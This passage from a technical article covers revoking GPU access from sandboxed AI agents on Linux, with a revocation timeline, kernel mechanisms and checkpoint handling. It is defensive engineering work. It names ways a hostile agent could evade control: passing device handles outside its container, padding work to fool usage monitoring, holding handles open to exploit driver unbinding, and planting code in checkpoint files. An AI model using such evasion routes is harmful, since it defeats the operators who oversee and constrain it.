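### How much a log reveals about the computation

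These records may not be enough to tell what an agent used the GPU for. An agent that used 40 gigabytes of GPU memory and kept the card fully busy for three hours might have been tuning a kernel as agreed, training an unauthorised model, cracking passwords or searching for weak memory cells. A complete trace of the computation would show which, but recording one is impractical because an NVIDIA A10 can move more than two million gigabytes an hour within its own memory.

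A device log is poor evidence of what an agent ran on a device, but it is useful for other questions. If a GPU's firmware fails a check, investigators can use the log to narrow their search to the agents that held the card since the last successful check. After NVIDIA discloses a driver flaw, the log shows which agents could have exploited it. It can also show that an agent's use of a device doesn't match its stated purpose, such as nine hours of work under a grant for a ten-minute benchmark.

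Usage patterns can reveal more about a computation than usage totals. The time-slicing attack by Kim and colleagues recognised models from the lengths of their turns on the device alone, and an operator with access to hardware counters could presumably do at least as well. But the attack chose from a known list of models, and the programs were not disguised. An agent that expected monitoring could add unnecessary work to make one computation resemble another.

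Operators can learn more by controlling how code reaches the GPU. If each test runs in its own short-lived GPU container, the service that starts the container can first save the code, the inputs and the container image's identifier where the agent can't change them. An investigator can then read the code and run it again, although the results may differ slightly because parallel programs don't always add numbers in the same order. The saved copy will not include code that the program downloads or generates during the test. Blocking network access prevents the downloads, but finding out what the program generated may require running it again.

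## Taking a device back from a running agent

When tune-17's grant ended at 18:00, the operator withdrew its permission to open a GPU but left it with a working handle.

Revocation means ending a process's access to a device whether or not the process cooperates. It is complete when the operator has achieved three results:

- Blocking: the agent cannot open the device again.
- Disconnection: no process can use the device through a handle or memory mapping that came from the agent's grant.
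- Clearing: none of the agent's work is still queued or running on the device, and none of its data remains where the next user could read it.

Changing a file's mode, its access list or the device filter achieves only blocking.

### What survives a permission change

The kernel checks file permissions and the device filter when a program opens a device file. The filter's source code, in the Linux kernel's *device_cgroup.c*, describes this as a check on an "inode operation", meaning an operation on the file's entry in the file system, such as opening it. An ioctl on an already open handle is not an inode operation, so it doesn't trigger the check. The Linux kernel's documentation for the original filter likewise describes it as restricting only the opening and creation of device files.

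The kernel calls the newer filter at the same point as the older check. The "read" and "write" in a filter rule refer to how a program opens the file, not to each later transfer. The newer filter is easier to misread because, according to eBPF Docs, the kernel runs the filter program when a process "wishes to utilize a device", which sounds like every use.

When a process successfully opens a device, the kernel creates an object and returns a handle, which is only a number that refers to that object. Child processes inherit references to the same object, and any process that receives the handle through a Unix socket gets one too. A memory mapping of the device also holds a reference. The kernel doesn't notify the driver that the file has closed until the last reference is gone, which is normally when the driver stops the remaining work and frees the memory.

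If the agent passed its handle to a helper outside the container, killing the agent therefore leaves the helper with a working GPU.

Refusing every further ioctl would not stop a CUDA program either, since it submits work through mapped memory. The GPU can run work already in its queue without the CPU, so a program that has queued 1,000 CUDA kernels of 300 milliseconds each has given it five minutes of work. Control groups can also pause the agent's processes, but the queued work continues, and the processes keep their handles and GPU memory.

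### The kernel's plan for a GPU that disappears

Some BSD systems have a general system call for revoking open handles. Linux doesn't, although it has a special command for revoking handles to keyboards and mice. Its closest equivalent for GPUs is a set of rules for a device that disappears while programs are using it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Userland interfaces* applies these rules to an unplugged card, an unrecoverable crash and a forced unbinding of the driver.

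| What a program does after the GPU has gone | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Opens the device file | The attempt fails |
| Sends an ioctl | It normally fails with a "no such device" error |
| Waits for a job that can no longer run | The driver marks the job as finished, with an error |
| Reads or writes memory it had mapped | The access completes, but the result is undefined |

This is close to what an operator needs to disconnect a device. However, the text is labelled as a plan, and the documentation for Linux 7.1 still includes a note from May 2020 that the implementation "is not there yet". The plan covers drivers in the kernel's own graphics system, such as AMD's and Intel's. NVIDIA's compute files, such as /dev/nvidia0, belong to a separate interface, so an operator should not assume that they follow the plan.

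The plan also lets programs delay the clean-up, because a driver can discard its records of a missing GPU only after every program has closed its handles and removed its mappings. This includes handles to dma-bufs, which are blocks of memory that one process can share with another. If the GPU comes back before the clean-up, Linux treats it as a new device with a new number. A broker that uses device numbers in its filter rules has to look up the number again after rebinding a driver, or its old rule will not cover the GPU.

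Kernel developers have been working on a more general mechanism called revocable. *Revocable* (Shih, 2025) presents it as protection against use-after-free errors, in which a program uses an open handle after the device and the driver's records of it are gone. Code requests a short-lived reference each time it needs the device. Once the driver marks the device as gone, new requests fail, and the driver waits for existing references to end before it frees anything.

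A version from November 2025 came especially close to revoking open handles. In it, Shih replaced a handle's file operations with wrappers that stop calling the driver once the driver has revoked the resource.

The mechanism nearly became part of Linux 7.0. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's core driver code, had accepted it, according to *The reverting of revocable* (Corbet, 2026). Johan Hovold then objected that nothing in the kernel used it and that it contained race conditions, which are errors that depend on the exact order of events. Jason Gunthorpe called interfaces that allow access to an unregistered device "dangerous" and argued that the kernel should instead run driver operations only where the device cannot disappear. Kroah-Hartman removed the code on 6 February 2026.

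Shih (2026) submitted an eleventh version in May. It applies the mechanism to general-purpose input/output pins and a controller in ChromeOS devices, not to GPUs. Krummrich (2026), another kernel developer, had cited the kernel's graphics system as a good example of where the mechanism could help.

Revocable would still not be enough for a broker, because it protects the kernel when a device disappears for everyone, while a broker has to disconnect one agent without affecting the GPU's other users. Wrapping file operations also would not stop a program from writing to memory it had already mapped. For now, the dependable way to disconnect an agent is to end every process that holds a reference to the device.

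### Winninger's grant for one session

*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents on a developer's laptop. The sandbox normally runs the agent in a virtual machine and uses a container only for GPU work, because GPU passthrough would be too inconvenient. In the container, the agent has its own account, which is not in the video or render group. When a session starts, the sandbox adds that account to the access list of every file matching /dev/nvidia*, with read and write permission, and it removes those entries when the session ends.

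This has two of the main features of a device grant, a named subject and a limited duration. It also needs no privilege inside the container, where the agent has no capabilities and cannot gain any. However, the wildcard can match more files than the agent needs. On a laptop with one GPU, the extra files are probably only those for memory tracing and display modes, which a CUDA program can do without. On a larger machine the wildcard matters much more, because it also matches other GPUs. *Container NVIDIA GPU*, by ssup2, shows a listing from a container with four GPUs, and the pattern would match all four as well as the control files. On the eight-GPU server, the same command would give the agent everyone's GPUs.

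A wildcard can also grant too little. The shell expands it once, so a file that NVIDIA's tools create later gets no entry. For example, /dev/nvidia-uvm sometimes does not exist until the first CUDA program runs. Naming the GPU's file and the two control files, after checking that they exist, avoids both problems.

The access list may have no effect if the device files have NVIDIA's default mode, 0666. The agent's account could then open them even without an entry, both before and after the session, unless the container hid them. Winninger does not give the mode on the laptop. An operator can set the mode to 0660, or replace the agent's entry at the end of the session with one that grants nothing. Linux uses an account's own entry instead of the permissions for everyone else, so an empty entry blocks the agent even under mode 0666, whereas deleting the entry would leave the agent with access.

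A process that survives the session keeps any device handle it opened, even after the device is removed from the access list. Ending the container normally closes these handles, because Linux kills a container's remaining processes when its first process ends. However, a handle stays open if the agent has passed it to a process outside the container. If the launch script crashes, the container may keep running and the device's entry may stay on the access list. A separate timer that stops the container would cover this case.

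Winninger accepts that the container will not confine an agent that compromises the GPU driver, and notes that MIG and vGPU are unavailable on the laptop's RTX 4090. Accepting this risk is reasonable for one developer who trusts the agent that far, but a server with several users needs more than a session entry.

### When a systemd reload removes the GPU

A long-standing fault in GPU containers can unintentionally block a running container's access to its GPU. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* explains that its older method of adding a GPU to a container changes the device filter without notifying runc, the program that creates the container, so the container's official configuration omits the GPU. Most Linux machines use systemd to start services and manage their control groups. When an administrator runs "systemctl daemon-reload", which makes systemd reread its configuration files, systemd can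 reapply the container's configuration and remove the GPU from the filter. On affected systems, changing the container's processor or memory limits can do the same.

Programs in the container then report "Failed to initialize NVML: Unknown Error", where NVML is the library that nvidia-smi uses. The test by k-candidate (2025), in *nvidia-container-toolkit*, starts a new nvidia-smi process every ten seconds and reloads systemd, after which the GPU is no longer detected. Each new process has to open the device files, so the test detects when opening them is blocked, but it does not show what happens to a program that already has them open.

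Such a program should keep working, given where the kernel makes its check. However, *Troubleshooting*, from the self-driving software company TIER IV, links the fault to training that stops. This may be because the training program starts new worker processes, each of which has to open the GPU. An operator therefore can't assume that a blocked job will stop or that an important job will continue.

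The fault can also go unnoticed for a long time. In *Failed to initialize NVML*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user reports that a dashboard worked for hours or days before failing. The dashboard starts nvidia-smi when someone opens it, so the container could have lost its GPU well before anyone looked.

NVIDIA's remedy is to delete the container. When the user or an orchestration system starts it again, it gets the GPU back because its settings still include the GPU request. If a broker blocked a device without changing those settings, the agent could likewise regain the device after an automatic restart.

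To prevent the fault, NVIDIA recommends listing the device files explicitly or using CDI, which includes the GPU in the container's official configuration. NVIDIA's container runtime has used a CDI specification by default since version 1.18.0. But NVIDIA says Docker's --gpus option is affected, and the AI agent OpenClaw uses that option to give its Docker sandbox a GPU.

The repair can undo a revocation. If a broker removes the GPU from the live filter but leaves it in the official configuration, the next reload may put it back. A broker can avoid this by attaching its own filter program to the parent control group. Linux can require every applicable program to allow access before a device is opened, so restoring the container's program would not override the broker's block.

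### Ways to end access

The methods differ mainly in how many people they affect and in what happens if a process still has the GPU open.

| Method | Privilege needed | Effect on other users | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill every process in the control group | Permission to write to the group's "cgroup.kill" file | None outside the group | A process stuck in a driver call may not die, and a handle passed outside the group survives |
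| Delete the pod | Permission to delete it in Kubernetes | None outside the pod | A forced deletion can remove the record while the container keeps running |
| Stop the virtual machine | Control of the hypervisor | None outside the VM | The guest can ignore a polite request, and a hung hypervisor process keeps the GPU |
| Unbind the driver | Root on the host | Everyone using that GPU loses it | The operation can hang or crash the kernel |
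| Destroy the MIG partition | Access to the MIG configuration file, normally root only | None in other partitions | NVIDIA's tool normally refuses while a process is using the partition |
| Reset the device | Root on the host | Everyone on that GPU, and sometimes users of linked GPUs | NVIDIA's tool normally refuses while the GPU is in use, and a failed reset can leave it unusable |

Killing the control group should usually come first. Unlike killing processes one at a time, this also catches any that the agent starts during the operation. As each process ends, the kernel closes its handles and removes its mappings, and the driver can then stop its work. Deleting a pod has much the same result but takes longer, because Kubernetes first gives the containers time to stop by themselves. If a controller manages the pod, it may also start a replacement with the same GPU request.

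Disconnection is simpler when a virtual machine has the whole GPU. The hypervisor process holds the host's handle to the GPU, so stopping that process disconnects every program in the guest, including any that the agent has hidden from the guest's tools. Removing the GPU from a running guest is less useful with an untrusted agent, because the guest's kernel has to cooperate.

Unbinding the driver takes the GPU away from every process at once, but it is also the method most likely to harm the host. The Linux kernel documentation's *Revocable Resource Management* explains that a common kernel mechanism frees a driver's resources at unbinding "irrespective of any potential active users". Unless the driver is written to allow for this, an old handle can still point to memory that the kernel has already freed. Shih describes how any operation on such a handle, even closing it, could crash a ChromeOS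 machine. In a June 2026 thread with Kroah-Hartman (2026), a developer traced a similar error in a Dell driver to unbinding.

These were not GPU drivers, but if a GPU driver had a flaw like this, an agent that expects to lose its GPU could keep a handle open on purpose and might then be able to corrupt kernel memory. An operator should unbind a driver only after confirming that no untrusted process has the device open.

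Destroying a MIG partition and resetting a GPU also work better for clearing a device than for disconnecting an agent, because both normally require that no process is using the hardware. If several agents share a GPU by time-slicing, resetting it for one agent destroys the others' work, so the operator has to rely on the driver to clear the departing agent's memory.

A program can hang a GPU so badly that the driver cannot recover it, a state Linux calls "wedged". According to the Linux kernel documentation, a driver that supports reporting this state must first stop the device's DMA to system memory, end its communication with other devices and reject new requests. The driver then announces the fault with a list of suggested remedies, beginning with the least disruptive. The two main ones are rebinding the driver and resetting the bus. A broker could act on these announcements, but it must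 make sure that no process is still using the GPU before it tries either remedy.

The announcement may include the process thought to be responsible, so that software can ban a program that keeps hanging the GPU. The documentation warns that this information may be imprecise, so it is stronger grounds for investigating an agent than for penalizing it automatically.

### From expiry to release

Suppose tune-17 has sole use of one of the server's eight GPUs, and its grant again ends at 18:00. The times below are examples, since stopping a program and resetting a GPU can take seconds or minutes.

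| Time | What the broker does | What has to happen before it continues |
|---|---|---|
| 17:50:00 | Warns the agent that ten minutes remain | Nothing, because the agent cannot delay expiry |
| 18:00:00 | Marks the grant as expired, turns off automatic restarts and blocks new opens | A test inside the sandbox fails to open the GPU |
| 18:00:05 | Asks the container to stop | The container exits, or 30 seconds pass |
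| 18:00:35 | Kills everything left in the control group | The kernel reports that the group is empty |
| 18:00:37 | Searches the host for handles and mappings | No unexpected process has the GPU open |
| 18:00:40 | Resets the GPU | The driver finds the GPU again |
| 18:01:00 | Checks the GPU's firmware, error counters and results on a short test program | Every check passes |
| 18:02:00 | Records the release and marks the GPU as free | The external log confirms the record |

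The broker blocks access before killing processes so that none can open a new handle while it is closing the old ones. It searches after the kill to find any process the kill missed, such as a helper with a copy of the handle. The search has to include /dev/nvidiactl and /dev/nvidia-uvm, which users of the other seven GPUs also have open, so the broker has to compare each process with its current grants. NVIDIA's background services may also have the GPU open, and the broker may need to stop them before the reset.

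The firmware check follows the reset because a reset does not repair altered firmware. A short test program can detect a card that now produces wrong results or no longer works, but it can't prove that the card is clean.

If any step fails, the broker should keep the GPU out of use and alert the operator. A process stuck inside the driver may disappear only when the host restarts, and a restart would interrupt the other seven jobs. If the cause looks like an ordinary fault, the operator can leave the GPU idle until those jobs finish. If the agent may have attacked the driver, the whole host may be compromised, and waiting gives the attacker more time. When the operator suspects an attack, the broker should also skip the ten-minute warning, block new opens and kill the control group at once.

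Taking a device back requires no privilege inside the sandbox. The agent receives a warning and saves its files with its ordinary permissions. The user who started it needs only the right to ask the broker to end the grant. The broker needs permission to change the device filter, kill the control group, inspect other users' processes and reset the GPU, which on Linux means root or something close to it. A careful design would put each of these operations in a small helper that accepts only a grant's identifier, so that a flaw in the code that communicates with agents does not expose a general root shell.

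If the broker crashes at 17:59, nothing stops tune-17 at 18:00. The broker should save expiry times to disk and deal with overdue grants as soon as it restarts. As a backstop, the operator can use systemd's limit on how long a service runs to stop the container even if the broker is down.

### Saving work before the GPU goes

Killing a process destroys everything it had in GPU memory. An agent timing a CUDA kernel loses one benchmark, but an agent training a model loses all training progress since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the training state from which it can resume.

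A model with 3 billion parameters takes up 12 gigabytes if each parameter takes 4 bytes. If the training method also keeps two running averages of the same size for each parameter, a checkpoint takes up 36 gigabytes, and writing it at 1 gigabyte per second takes 36 seconds. If the program waited until the 30-second stopping period in the timeline to start saving, the broker would kill it before it finished. The warning at 17:50 leaves plenty of time. The program should also write each checkpoint to a new file and delete the old one only when the new one is complete.

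Without a warning, how much training is lost depends on how often the program saves. If it saves every 30 minutes, an interruption at a random moment loses 15 minutes of training on average. If training has to pause for each 36-second save, saving adds 2% to the running time. Saving every ten minutes would reduce the average loss to five minutes but add 6%. The extra running time is hard to justify when grants end on schedule, but may be worth it on a machine where the operator often has to take GPUs back early.

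NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint tool can move a CUDA program's GPU state into host memory, release the GPU and restore the program later. An operator could use it to pause an agent's job without relying on the agent to write checkpoint code. But the tool works through the CUDA driver library inside the agent's own process, and a hostile agent can alter or avoid that library. So the broker still has to kill the process, or at least check for remaining handles to the GPU, before giving the GPU to anyone else.

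The agent wrote the checkpoint, so the operator should treat the file as untrusted. Files in some common formats for saving Python data can run code when a program loads them. If the operator loads the checkpoint outside the sandbox to resume training or inspect the model, that code could give the agent access it never had while running. The operator can reduce this risk by loading the file only in another sandbox or by using a format that stores numbers and no code.
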